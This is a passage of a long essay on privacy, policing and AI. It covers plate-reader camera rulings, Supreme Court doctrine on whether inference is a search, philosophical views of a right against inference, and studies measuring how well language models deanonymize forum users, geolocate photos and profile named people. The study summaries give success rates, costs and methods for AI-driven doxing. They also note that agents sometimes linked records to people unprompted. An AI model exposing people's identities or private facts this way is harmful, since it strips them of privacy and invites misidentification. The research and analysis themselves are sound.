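In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama declined to follow *Kyle* in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports Lewis's view that the database provides only "a snapshot" of a car on a public road. Lewis also said he could not speculate about what Flock might be able to do in the future, in wording close to that of *United States v. Martin*, a 2024 decision from Richmond, Virginia.

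By early December 2026, no federal appeals court appeared to have decided whether a plate-reader query is a search. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, heard arguments on July 29 in *United States v. Slaybaugh*, an appeal from another of Lewis's cases. Georgia and fifteen other states support the government in a brief from the Georgia Attorney General's office.

### How many sightings are too many

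*Sturdivant* also lists the number of sightings in earlier cases, including *Porter*, *Brown* and *Bowers*. The table adds the more recent rulings. The daily figures are approximate.

| Case | Sightings | Period | Per day | Did police need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Porter* (Illinois, 2022) | 2 | Not reported | n/a | No |
| *Riley* (California, 2026) | 4 from each of two cities | Not reported | n/a | No |
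| *Brown* (Illinois, 2021) | About 24 | 10 weeks | 0.3 | No |
| *Sturdivant* (Ohio, 2025) | At least 26 | 6 weeks | 0.6 | No |
| *Bowers* (Pennsylvania, 2021) | 106 | 4.5 months | 0.8 | No |
| *Kyle* (Oklahoma, 2026) | More than 50 | 1 month | 1.7 | Yes |
| *Schmidt* (Virginia, 2026) | About 475 and 325 | 4.5 months | 2 to 3 | No |
| Judge Lewis's ruling (Alabama, 2026) | Not reported | Not reported | n/a | No |

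The number of sightings does not explain these results. At two or three a day, Norfolk's 21-day database would hold roughly 40 to 60 photographs of each plaintiff's car, about as many as Alaniz obtained on Kyle. Davis noted that the police in *Carpenter* had received an average of 101 location points a day, at least thirty times as many as Norfolk's cameras produced. Hill acknowledged that Flock's records are less detailed than a phone's but did not think they had to be as detailed to need protection.

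The facts of the two cases explain part of the difference. The sightings of Kyle came from a network covering several states, and an officer had used them to question her. In Norfolk, the judge considered what police might learn about two people they had never looked up. But a judge who agreed with Davis about the law would probably have ruled against Kyle as well.

### Gaps between the cameras

Davis relied mainly on the gaps in the cameras' coverage. Norfolk has about 1,700 miles of road, and on days when the cameras photographed a plaintiff's car more than once, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. He compared the system to Baltimore's aerial pictures seen through a sheet of black paper with 75 holes. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) makes the same argument, describing the company's records as separate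 observations at fixed points.

The Institute for Justice answered, in a brief for the drivers, that police could mine such records for "patterns and routines." Its experts showed that the data could help reconstruct someone's probable route. Davis thought an estimated route was very different from a record of an actual one. He also accepted that a well-placed camera could connect a driver with a single church or business. But he thought the Constitution was concerned with systems that reveal all or nearly all of a person's movements.

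This is a sensible way to distinguish a few cameras from Baltimore's planes, but a poor measure of what a person could lose. A single camera near Kemp's neurologist's building could reveal her one secret, even though most of Dayton's streets have no cameras.

A city may need only a few cameras to track when cars come and go. Marco Island put license plate readers on all three bridges to the mainland, so it can record every car that enters or leaves. Three residents sued in *Schemel v. City of Marco Island*, and a federal court dismissed their complaint, according to the Cato Institute. The records go back up to three years and show how long each car stays away, but not where the residents go on either side of the bridges.

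Massachusetts's highest court also ruled for the police in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), which involved license plate readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod. But it warned that "enough cameras in enough locations" could invade a reasonable expectation of privacy. Davis and Calabrese said much the same.

These warnings are a problem for the third premise. Several judges approved the systems partly because they were still incomplete, so their rulings give police weaker support each time a city adds cameras. If public visibility settled the matter, it would be enough that anyone can read a license plate, and the number of cameras would not matter.

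Calabrese came close to treating visibility as enough. He held that the rules on license plates, which he traced to the plain view doctrine, controlled the case. He relied on a 2006 appeals court decision, *United States v. Ellison*, in which an officer ran a plate through a police database and learned that the car's owner was wanted. That court said the computer merely gave the officer existing information more quickly. Calabrese called plate-reader queries "only a marginal extension" of *Ellison*. That seems to understate the difference, because the state already had the owner's registration and warrant on file in *Ellison*, whereas no record of Sturdivant's whereabouts existed until the cameras made one.

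His result is easier to defend than his reasoning. The photograph that identified Sturdivant showed a single sighting of a car police were already looking for, and an officer parked at the same spot could have seen it too. An agent later built a 131-slide timeline of Sturdivant's movements, combining 22 plate-reader photographs with other footage and with phone records obtained under a warrant.

### What the system can do now and what it may do later

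Lewis and Hill also disagreed about whether judges may consider how the technology might develop. Hill worried that plate readers could come to resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city." Lewis thought a court had to rule on the system as it was.

Hill's approach has some support in *Kyllo*. Lewis's approach has some support in *Karo*, where the Supreme Court remarked that potential invasions of privacy are not searches. Calabrese quoted that remark against Sturdivant.

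"Potential" has two meanings here, though. It can mean cameras that a city has not bought yet, and Lewis had good reason not to decide a criminal case based on those. It can also mean what an existing database would return if an officer typed in a plate number, which anyone with a password can check without speculating about future technology. Davis considered this second kind of potential in Norfolk, and courts elsewhere should too.

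### Whether *Chatrie* reaches the road

Davis and Calabrese ruled before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. The first ruling on plate readers after *Chatrie* appears to have been *United States v. Riley*, from a federal trial court in California in September 2026. It is unrelated to the helicopter case. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried two cities' cameras and received four photographs from each city. Orin Kerr, writing for Reason, quotes the court's conclusion that these were not an "all-encompassing record" of the defendant's whereabouts.

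That conclusion fits *Carpenter* better than *Chatrie*. The California court asked how much the police had obtained, while Justice Kagan had doubted that a search should be measured that way when police could choose from a vast database. But the California case involved city camera networks, whose records were much less complete than Google's. Kerr himself expects *Chatrie* to lead to a rethinking of plate readers.

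Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*, observing that phones also move through public places, where anyone can see their owners. This is true but does not fully answer the government, because phones also go indoors, while a plate reader records only what is on the street. The five justices in *Jones* who objected to a month of GPS tracking give Hill better support, since the Jeep in that case was also on public roads. But a GPS tracker follows one car continuously, so *Jones* does not settle how many gaps a record may have before the objection no longer applies.

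### State courts and legislatures

In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) reads recent federal and state cases as indicating that plate readers are unconstitutional. Most older decisions reached the opposite conclusion. In October 2025, Virginia's Court of Appeals held in *Commonwealth v. Church* that Norfolk's cameras were less intrusive than the surveillance in *Carpenter* or in Baltimore, even when the city kept records for 30 days. The day after *Kyle*, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's network, Reason reported.

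Some defendants have won without relying on the Constitution. In September 2024, an Oklahoma state court suppressed plate-reader evidence in *State v. Ifabiyi* because state law did not allow police to use plate readers that way, according to a press release from the Oklahoma House of Representatives.

Virginia's legislature took a middle course with a 2025 law that lets police search the records when they reasonably suspect a crime, are looking for a missing or endangered person, or are following up certain hotlist alerts. The law also requires audits and bars police from sharing the data outside the state. Davis took it as some evidence that Virginians regard plate readers as reasonable within these limits. It could equally be evidence that they did not trust police to use the readers without limits. Alaniz's first query probably would not have met Virginia's standard, because a California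 plate is no reason to suspect a crime.

### Cameras that watch one place

Police also fix video cameras to utility poles and leave them pointed at a single building. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the federal appeals court in Chicago considered three cameras that had recorded suspected methamphetamine dealer Travis Tuggle's house and a related property in Illinois for about eighteen months. The court held that this was not a search, because the front of the house was visible from the street and the cameras could not follow Tuggle anywhere else. The judges were uneasy about the result, but thought Supreme Court precedent required it.

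Other courts have found this harder. In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), six appeals judges in Boston split evenly on whether filming the front of a house for eight months was a search, but all agreed that prosecutors could use the footage. Massachusetts's highest court had held in *Commonwealth v. Mora* (2020) that long-term filming of a home required a warrant under the state constitution. Colorado's highest court reached a similar result under the Fourth Amendment in *People v. Tafoya* (2021), where police had filmed a fenced yard for three months.

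A pole camera continuously records one place, while a plate-reader network records brief sightings of a car at many places. Courts have approved both kinds of surveillance partly because of what each one misses, but a police department that has both can use one to fill the gaps in the other.

The appeals court that reserved judgment on adding AI to pole cameras recognized this danger, and CRS quotes the court's concern about "a far more comprehensive portrait of an individual's life." In *Schmidt*, however, Davis refused to count what police could learn by combining plate records with other techniques. He reasoned that the more extra work officers have to do, the less the plate readers themselves reveal.

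His rule is appealing because without some such limit, any tool that supplied one piece of information could count as a search, and so could a conversation with a neighbor. But the rule is based on the assumption that officers must do real work to fill in the gaps. Software that automatically matches a plate record with footage from nearby cameras would remove most of that work, and under the rule a city could add one limited system after another without conducting a search. Courts could avoid this by treating systems that police have linked into one searchable database as a single system, without treating ordinary detective work as a search.

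### Crimes solved and searches abused

Plate readers help police. Norfolk has used its cameras to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that left the scenes of violent crimes. Tokson notes that the technology's defenders cite studies suggesting it can reduce car theft and help solve other crimes. Individual successes don't show how many of these crimes police would have solved without the cameras.

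Police would keep much of this benefit if they needed a warrant to search people's past movements. They can use a hotlist to spot a stolen car as it passes a camera, even if the system immediately deletes the record of every car that doesn't match. Sturdivant's case depended on stored photographs, but Calabrese thought the police probably had enough evidence for a warrant and had time to get one. A warrant requirement would hinder officers more when they have only a hunch, as Alaniz did, but its purpose is to prevent those searches.

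The evidence of misuse also consists mostly of individual cases. Tokson mentions numerous reports of officers using plate readers to stalk women, and Sanders mentions dozens of recorded cases of police misuse overall. These cases can't show how common misuse is, because an officer who enters "investigation" as the reason for looking up a former girlfriend leaves a record that looks like thousands of others. More than 80 cities have canceled their plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them.

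In May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his office only wanted to get her to a hospital. If so, the search might well have qualified as an emergency even if the law required a warrant. But the officers could search without first convincing a judge that there was an emergency or getting the cities that owned the cameras to approve that particular search.

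## Whether drawing an inference can be a search

The argument's fourth premise is that anything inferred from lawfully obtained facts is also lawfully obtained. Police could hardly work without such a rule. To get a warrant, an officer has to infer from what he has seen that evidence is probably somewhere he has not yet looked. If that inference were a search, he would need probable cause before he could work out whether he had it.

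AI systems depend heavily on this premise. Judith Kemp's posts show that she gardens and has left a string quartet, but none mentions Parkinson's disease, so an AI system could only infer it.

### Heat on a wall, ether in a house

US Supreme Court justices argued about inference most directly in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a case in which agents had measured the heat on the outside of a house with a thermal imager. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the agents had learned only that a roof and a wall were warm, and had inferred the rest. He found it "quite absurd" to call their thinking a search, whether they concluded rightly that Kyllo was growing marijuana or wrongly that someone was taking a sauna. Police draw similar conclusions from utility bills and from garbage left out for collection, which the Court had allowed them to examine in *California v. Greenwood* (1988).

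Justice Antonin Scalia answered for the majority that this reasoning would excuse even radar that detects people through walls, because someone always has to interpret the signal. No such device produces "an 8-by-10 Kodak glossy that needs no analysis." He rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search" as contrary to an earlier case about a radio beeper.

That case was the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Karo* (1984). Drug agents learned that Karo and two associates had ordered 50 gallons of ether from an informant, who said they wanted it to extract cocaine from clothing. With the informant's consent, the agents supplied a can with a beeper inside and followed it through a series of houses and storage lockers. The Court held that monitoring the beeper inside a house was a search. Agents would have needed a warrant to enter the house and check that the ether was there, and the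 Court saw no difference when they checked by radio.

Scalia treated *Karo* as a case about inference because the agents had to infer the presence of a can of ether from a radio signal. Stevens replied that the illegal act was monitoring a private home, not drawing inferences afterwards. The facts support Stevens. At one storage facility, the beeper did not reveal which locker held the ether, and agents found the locker by its smell. The Court did not consider this an illegal search, although the agents had to infer the contents of a closed locker from an odor.

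The two justices disagreed less than they had first thought. Stevens explained in a footnote that he meant only that an inference cannot be a search. Scalia replied in another footnote that if this was the point, "we certainly agree." Every justice joined one of the two opinions, so the whole Court accepted that an inference by itself is not a search. The justices disagreed over whether measuring the heat was a search.

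Chief Justice John Roberts repeated Scalia's answer in the US Supreme Court case *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The government had argued that the phone records were too imprecise to invade anyone's privacy, since they placed a phone only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Roberts replied that police could combine the records with other information to work out where Carpenter had been. The law firm ZwillGen's *Summary of Supreme Court's Decision in Carpenter v. United States* (2018) lists such inferences among the Court's reasons for protecting the records.

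In all three cases, the defendants disputed how police had obtained the data, whether by scanning the wall, monitoring the beeper or acquiring the phone records. None of the decisions holds that police conduct a search merely by reasoning from facts they have lawfully seen. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court likewise held that police conducted a search when they gained access to the location data, not when they worked out which phone probably belonged to the robber.

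Courts also judge a conclusion by the facts behind it when some of those facts were obtained unlawfully. In *Karo*, the justices disregarded what agents had learned by monitoring the beeper inside the house and asked whether the rest of the warrant application showed probable cause. It did, so the evidence was admissible.

### When the conclusion affects the collection

Inference can still help to make the collection of data a search, because some courts have considered what police could infer from the data. Few people would mind a stranger knowing the temperature of their garage roof, but Scalia objected to measuring it because agents could use the measurement to learn what was happening inside. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about a month of Antoine Jones's car journeys, and the Supreme Court did so about phone records.

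This weakens the fourth premise as a support for AI systems. A court may consider the likely inferences when it assesses the collection, so the operator of such a system cannot establish that the collection was lawful without regard to those inferences and then assume that every inference is permitted.

Stevens saw that this approach needs a limit. He imagined an officer who uses an infrared camera to watch a man carry a pizza into a house at night and concludes that somebody inside likes pizza. If collecting information became a search whenever someone could infer a private fact from it, police could hardly watch a street. In *Kyllo* the limit came from the special protection of homes, and in *Carpenter* from the unusual reach of phone records. The Supreme Court has not set a limit for publicly visible posts and photographs.

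AI also makes it harder to separate measuring from reasoning. A model that compares two of Kemp's handwritten recipes and detects that the letters have shrunk is measuring, much as the thermal imager did. When it connects the smaller letters with a complaint about sweet peas, it is drawing an inference that few police officers would think of. Stevens defended the agents in *Kyllo* partly because officers "far less gifted than Sherlock Holmes" would have reached the same conclusion. His defense applies less clearly to a conclusion that only a machine or a specialist would reach. A court could use this difference to treat some automated inferences as searches, but that would go beyond anything the Supreme Court has decided.

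### Public facts and private conclusions

The law therefore gives Kemp little protection against inference alone. Philosophers disagree about whether she still has a moral complaint against someone who works out her illness.

*Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) begins with Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It alerted its users when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress. Samaritans did not tell the people who wrote the posts or ask for their consent. It said that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue." Within days, petitioners accused the charity of breaching people's privacy, and Samaritans permanently withdrew the app nine days after the launch.

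In its defense, Samaritans could have cited Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known argument in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) that this right is a cluster of other rights, mainly over one's body and property. Someone who opens a safe to look at another person's picture violates her privacy, but only because she owns the picture and may decide who sees it. On Thomson's account, people have rights against certain ways of finding out a fact, but no right that the fact remain unknown.

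Thomson also thought people could waive these rights by accident, for instance by leaving a picture where a visitor could hardly avoid seeing it. In her view, a couple who quarrel loudly beside an open window have no right that passers-by not listen, and stopping to listen is at worst "Not Nice."

Thomson did not explicitly discuss inference, but Rumbold and Wilson think her view covers it. If a woman has waived her right over a school photograph, nobody violates her rights by working out from it which school she attended. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends a similar position, the "Inference Principle," under which someone who obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

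Rumbold and Wilson disagree. Their argument can be set out in five steps, the first of which they adapt from the philosopher Andrei Marmor:

1. People have a right to a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves, including over who learns private facts about them.
2. They keep this right over a private fact unless they waive it.
3. Nobody can waive a right unintentionally.
4. Someone who intentionally publishes one fact may not intend to publish a second fact that others can infer from it.
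5. She therefore keeps her right over the second fact, and anyone who deliberately works it out infringes that right if they have reason to think she wants it kept private.

Rumbold and Wilson illustrate this with Annabel, an imaginary actress with a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. She posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs for research, without realizing that a specialist could diagnose the disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, diagnoses it and tells the newspapers. They conclude that he has violated her right to privacy, because she meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis.

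Their claim about waiver is convincing. A man who gives his neighbor a key so that she can water the garden has not permitted her to use the swimming pool, even though the key lets her reach it. One could reply that people sometimes lose rights through carelessness, without waiving them. But it would be harsh to call Kemp careless, since most people don't know that losing one's sense of smell can be an early sign of Parkinson's.

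The argument is weaker at its first step. Thomson would deny that anyone has a right over a private fact that holds regardless of how others learn it, and if she is correct, Annabel has no such right to waive. Rumbold and Wilson rely largely on the intuition that Brian wrongs Annabel. But Brian also told the newspapers, which may account for much of that intuition. If he had worked out the diagnosis and kept it to himself, it would be less obvious that he had wronged her.

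Munch's dissertation on the morality of privacy, *Don't Look* (2021), gives a better reason to think that inference itself can be wrong. Suppose one man uses an X-ray device to see what is in a woman's safe, and another predicts its contents from public facts about her. Munch argues that what the two men do need not differ morally if their evidence is about equally reliable. Someone who wants to harass gay people may act on a prediction as readily as on a photograph, so gay people have reason to fear both. This is so even though people often distrust purely statistical evidence, and many would hesitate to convict a woman of a crime because her work patterns suggested an 80% chance that she was in the building.

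Thomson's defenders can answer that the X-ray gets around a barrier the woman put up to protect her property, while the prediction uses nothing of hers. This may well make the X-ray worse, but it doesn't show that the prediction is harmless. If we protect the safe partly so that its owner can decide who knows what is inside, a reliable prediction defeats that purpose too.

### Noticing and prying

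The main objection to a right against inference is that it makes thinking a wrong. People constantly work things out about each other, often without choosing to. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of someone who notices a colleague's new clothes and better mood and correctly concludes that he is in a new relationship. They imagine Sherlock Holmes meeting a woman named Annabel at a party and deducing from her stories that she has a disorder. They accept that Holmes infringes her right if he makes any effort to deduce this, even if he never tells anyone.

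They soften this in several ways. A person has no duty to avoid a conclusion he cannot help drawing. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, a taste of his coq au vin may make it obvious whether he did. The right covers facts about people's lives but not judgments of their character, so anyone may conclude that a colleague is vain. And an infringement can be justified, as when someone who wants the family to help his sister tells them that she has lost her job.

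These replies distinguish idle noticing from deliberate inquiry. A man who overhears his neighbors arguing cannot avoid knowing that they are arguing, but he can avoid listening for the details. The distinction is sound, though many cases fall in between, and nobody could enforce a duty not to wonder about one's sister. *Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider, 2024) compares privacy violations to direct discrimination and holds that knowing something about a person can itself wrong her if the knowledge rests on illicit reasons. This view would extend moral criticism further into people's thoughts.

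The objection has much less force against software, because somebody has to decide to run a model on Kemp's posts. A rule that stopped a life insurer from doing so would still leave its employees free to think whatever they liked about her. The cases are harder when nobody asked for the inference, as when someone shows a chatbot Kemp's two recipes to compare the ingredients and it remarks on the handwriting. Even then, the user could decide not to ask any more about it.

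### Four cases

Suppose a neurologist on a train sees that the man opposite has a trembling hand and an unusually still face, and immediately recognizes the disease. Thomson would find no violation, and neither would Rumbold and Wilson, because she could not help noticing. If she then told the man's colleague in the next seat, Rumbold and Wilson would say she still had a duty not to pass on what she had learned. To object, Thomson would have to find some other right that the neurologist had violated, and it is hard to see which one, since the man is not her patient. Rumbold and Wilson's answer seems better here.

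A detective sees red mud on a suspect's boots and concludes that the suspect has been to the quarry where someone buried a body. If the mud was in plain sight, the suspect has no complaint on Thomson's view or under the Fourth Amendment. Turning over a boot in the suspect's hallway would be a search under *Hicks*, but drawing a conclusion from the visible mud is not a search.

Rumbold and Wilson would say that the detective may be infringing the suspect's right to privacy but is justified because he is trying to catch a murderer. This is an awkward way to describe ordinary police work, and most people would probably say that the suspect had no claim to privacy here. But it explains why the detective should not also work out whom the suspect is sleeping with and tell the whole station. Rumbold and Wilson think that catching a murderer justifies learning only some private facts and sharing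 them only with some people.

In the third case, a shop uses a model to predict from purchases which customers are pregnant. The shop holds its sales records legitimately, so the Inference Principle allows the prediction. Rumbold and Wilson would object that a woman who buys unscented lotion means to tell the shop only about the lotion. The shop also has good reason to think she would want to choose who hears about a pregnancy, and selling more cots is a poor justification for taking that choice away.

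They think analyzing tweets to find people with seasonal flu may be acceptable, because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their symptoms are fairly relaxed about it. They would object to detecting suicidal thoughts, as Radar tried to do. On this view, whether an inference is permissible depends on what people generally want to keep private, which varies between communities. They acknowledge that an ordinary photograph of a married woman with her hair uncovered may be a serious matter if she is an Orthodox Jew.

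The pregnancy case also shows that an inference can expose someone even if nobody at the company knows about it. Software could score a customer as likely to be pregnant and automatically mail her a coupon for baby clothes, and the first person to learn her secret might be whoever opens the mail at home. An account of privacy based only on what the company's employees believe would leave out this exposure.

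Kemp has a stronger complaint than the shopper. She published some of the traces herself, but a friend posted the wedding album and a camera recorded her car, so she could not have waived anything by publishing those. She also used a pseudonym on the gardening forum, which suggests she did not want people to connect those posts with her name. The insurer is looking for her illness on purpose, and it can hardly claim not to know that people usually want to keep an illness private. The Dayton police lack the detective's justification, because they do not suspect her of anything.

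Under Thomson's account, Kemp has very little to complain about, since nobody has opened her safe or listened through her wall. This is a reason to doubt that the account is complete. But in a Fourth Amendment case, Kemp would do better to challenge how the police gathered the traces, especially the plate records, because no Supreme Court decision treats drawing inferences from those traces as a search.

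### Guesses and mistakes

An inference is often only probable. Suppose one in a thousand women of Kemp's age has Parkinson's, and each of four traces is ten times as common among women with the disease as among women without it. If the traces are otherwise unrelated, one raises the probability that Kemp has the disease from 0.1% to about 1%. Two raise it to 9%, three to 50% and all four to 91%.

But the traces may be related. A stiff shoulder could explain the bent arm, the smaller handwriting and the easy-grip shears, so together these would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. A system that treated them as independent would be too confident.

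A weak guess reveals less than a near certainty and makes it easier for Kemp to deny that she is ill. But people often act on weak evidence. A school choosing between two teachers for a long project might pass her over because of a 50% chance of serious illness, and she might never learn why. Deliberately looking for a private fact can therefore be wrong even if the result is uncertain, though people should consider the probability when judging how serious the intrusion is.

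An inference's accuracy also does not determine whether police have conducted a search. An officer who opens an empty drawer has searched it, and Stevens did not think that being correct made an inference a search.

Munch's work also suggests that exposure can matter as well as reliability. He compares filming a man in his bathroom through shower steam with using an algorithm to predict what he is doing there. Even if each method is about 85% reliable, the filming may be worse because it exposes him to someone's view, which an inference does not do, however accurate it is.

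A false inference can pry into someone's life even though it reveals no secret. Suppose the same insurer examines a healthy woman with a stiff shoulder and a poor sense of smell, and wrongly concludes that she has Parkinson's. It has pried into her life just as it pried into Kemp's, and it may charge her more for a disease she does not have. To correct the mistake, she would probably have to send the insurer her medical records.

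## What AI systems can infer from public traces

How much the dispute over inference matters depends on how well AI systems can infer. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much these systems can work out about people from forum comments, interviews, photographs and scattered web pages. The systems often do well, but many of the people in these tests were easier to identify than Judith Kemp would be.

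### Reading someone's comments

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 public comments that 520 Reddit users had written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could tell about eight attributes, including age, sex, occupation, income and location. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes. The best, GPT-4, matched the researchers' labels on its first guess 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, and was 86.2% for location. The researchers estimated that using GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human labelers and took 1/240 of the time.

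Few writers would think to remove some of the clues. In the researchers' example, someone complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn," and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

The 85.5% measures agreement with careful readers, because the researchers did not check their labels with the Reddit users. If the researchers and the model both took a joke seriously, the answer counted as correct. The researchers also left out labels they were unsure of. But they could use search engines and see which forum a comment came from, while the models could not. They found almost no sign that the models had memorized the comments. The eight attributes did not include health, so the study only indirectly supports the idea that a model could work out Kemp's illness.

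### Putting a name to an account

Knowing that "latefrost" is a woman in her fifties in Dayton does not reveal her name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also find a person's name. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. It named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers estimated that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

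In a second experiment, the researchers used language models to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted the statistical technique that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. With both methods set so that 99% of their matches should be right, the language models found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for the older technique.

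Much of that gap exists because the older technique needs structured data such as ratings, and forum posts are unstructured. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the Netflix problem in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. With the least information, agents identified 79.2% of people, while a classical method identified 56.0%. Agents also sometimes linked records to people without being asked to identify anyone.

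Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts were easier to identify because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. In two smaller tests on Reddit, their agent named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers.

People who write more are also easier to identify. The researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between two groups of film forums, then tried to match each user's two halves using only the films discussed. When 90% of their matches were correct, they identified 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. "Latefrost" writes mostly about shears and sweet peas, so she is probably closer to the users who shared one film, unless she also mentions her work or family.

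Matching gets harder only gradually as the number of candidates grows. At the same 90% level, the system found 68.3% of the Hacker News accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extended this trend well beyond their data to project rates of about 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million.

### Real interviews and remembered people

Identification rates are much lower for people who were not selected for being easy to find. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. Wen and Li (2026) examined all of them in *AgentDoxx* and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. Scientists who described their past research were easier to identify, and Lermen and colleagues judged that their agent had correctly named 9 of 33 of them. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgment,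 because the true names are not public.

Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public details about real people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They tried 15 configurations of language models, and the best five named 47% to 48% of the people. Everyone tested had shared a lot about themselves online, so the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate for the whole population.

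Models have also improved quickly on this test. On a set of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The set included only interviews that at least one configuration had solved.

Some of this success comes from memorization. Three models named 15% to 28% of the 822 people without searching the web. Lermen and colleagues could not rule out memorization in their tests, but their systems did better when given more time to reason, which memorization alone would not explain. The loss of privacy is just as real for someone whose details a model has memorized. But memorization probably helps less with a music teacher whom few websites mention, so results for people with a large public presence are a poor guide to Kemp's risk.

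Agents also name the wrong people. When a model had the right person in its search results but still answered incorrectly, it usually named somebody else. The model's stated confidence helps filter out these errors. In six of the configurations, 18% to 45% of all answers were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model marked as high-confidence.

### Where a photograph was taken

For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California, some staged to look like selfies or snapshots at home. Because the photographs were new, the models were unlikely to have memorized them. The researchers compared 13 models with 268 people who had no special training at locating them. On average, the models built for step-by-step reasoning placed 11.6% of the photographs within 564 meters, the radius California law uses to define a precise location. This was about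 twice the rate for the people. GPT-5 reached 22% with three guesses. The models did worse on pictures of homes and their surroundings than on pictures taken in public places.

Finding the right city is easier. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models could move around a street scene, Gemini 3.0 Flash identified the city 50.1% of the time, with a median error of 5 km, compared with 7.1% and 996 km for humans. Results also depend on the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models and found that they did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts.

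Text and pictures reveal more together than either does alone. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) found that adding a revealing caption to Korean street views improved geolocation accuracy more than using a larger model did.

Systems can also score well on photo-location tests by recognizing the photographer. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined five standard tests and found that in four of them, between 56% and 98% of the pictures came from people whose other pictures were in the collections that specialized systems learn from or consult. On one test, keeping the same photographers from appearing in both the test and the collections cut the accuracy of three such systems at naming the country by 27 to 39 percentage points. Two general-purpose models that do not use those collections, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, then took the top two places.

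The general models' ability therefore seems genuine, although their makers may have trained them on some of the same pictures. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tested 23 models on rounds from broadcast location-guessing competitions and found no sign that earlier exposure to those rounds had raised their scores.

Finding where a picture was taken is also cheap. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports an average cost of about 12 to 17 cents per image with two commercial models. For that price, an investigator would often learn the city Kemp's garden is in, but much less often the street.

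### From a name to a profile

The life insurer in Kemp's case has an easier task than someone trying to unmask "latefrost," because it already knows her name. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a person's name and affiliation and assembles a profile from the web. The researchers tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes for less than $3, and 93% of the facts were correct, which leaves about seven mistakes per person. Human experts took 18 minutes and found only 15 facts, but all of theirs were correct.

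The researchers then profiled 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. With a different model, the agent took about six minutes per person, and the volunteers themselves confirmed 92% of the facts. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, it worked out a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, though no single post contained any of this.

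The researchers think their results are probably an upper bound, because about half of the participants were academics, who leave unusually full public records. But memorization explains very little of the results, since none of the ordinary models they tested got more than 7% of its facts right without web search.

### What a match is worth

Even an accurate tool can mislead police searching for a suspect among many people. Suppose Dayton police want to identify "latefrost" and compare her posts with public information about 100,000 people, including her. Their tool matches the posts to the right person 70% of the time and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others. On average, the search will produce 0.7 true matches and about ten false ones, so only about 6.5% of matches will be correct (0.7 ÷ 10.7).

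Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for such cases. Leaving out a term that this example does not need, it is:

Share of hits that are right = πT ÷ (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the chance, before anyone runs the tool, that a given candidate is the right person. T is the rate of true matches and F is the rate of false ones. In Dayton, π is 1 in 100,000, T is 0.7 and F is 1 in 10,000. The same tool's reliability depends heavily on the number of candidates.

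| People compared | True matches, on average | False matches, on average | Chance that a hit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1 | 41% |
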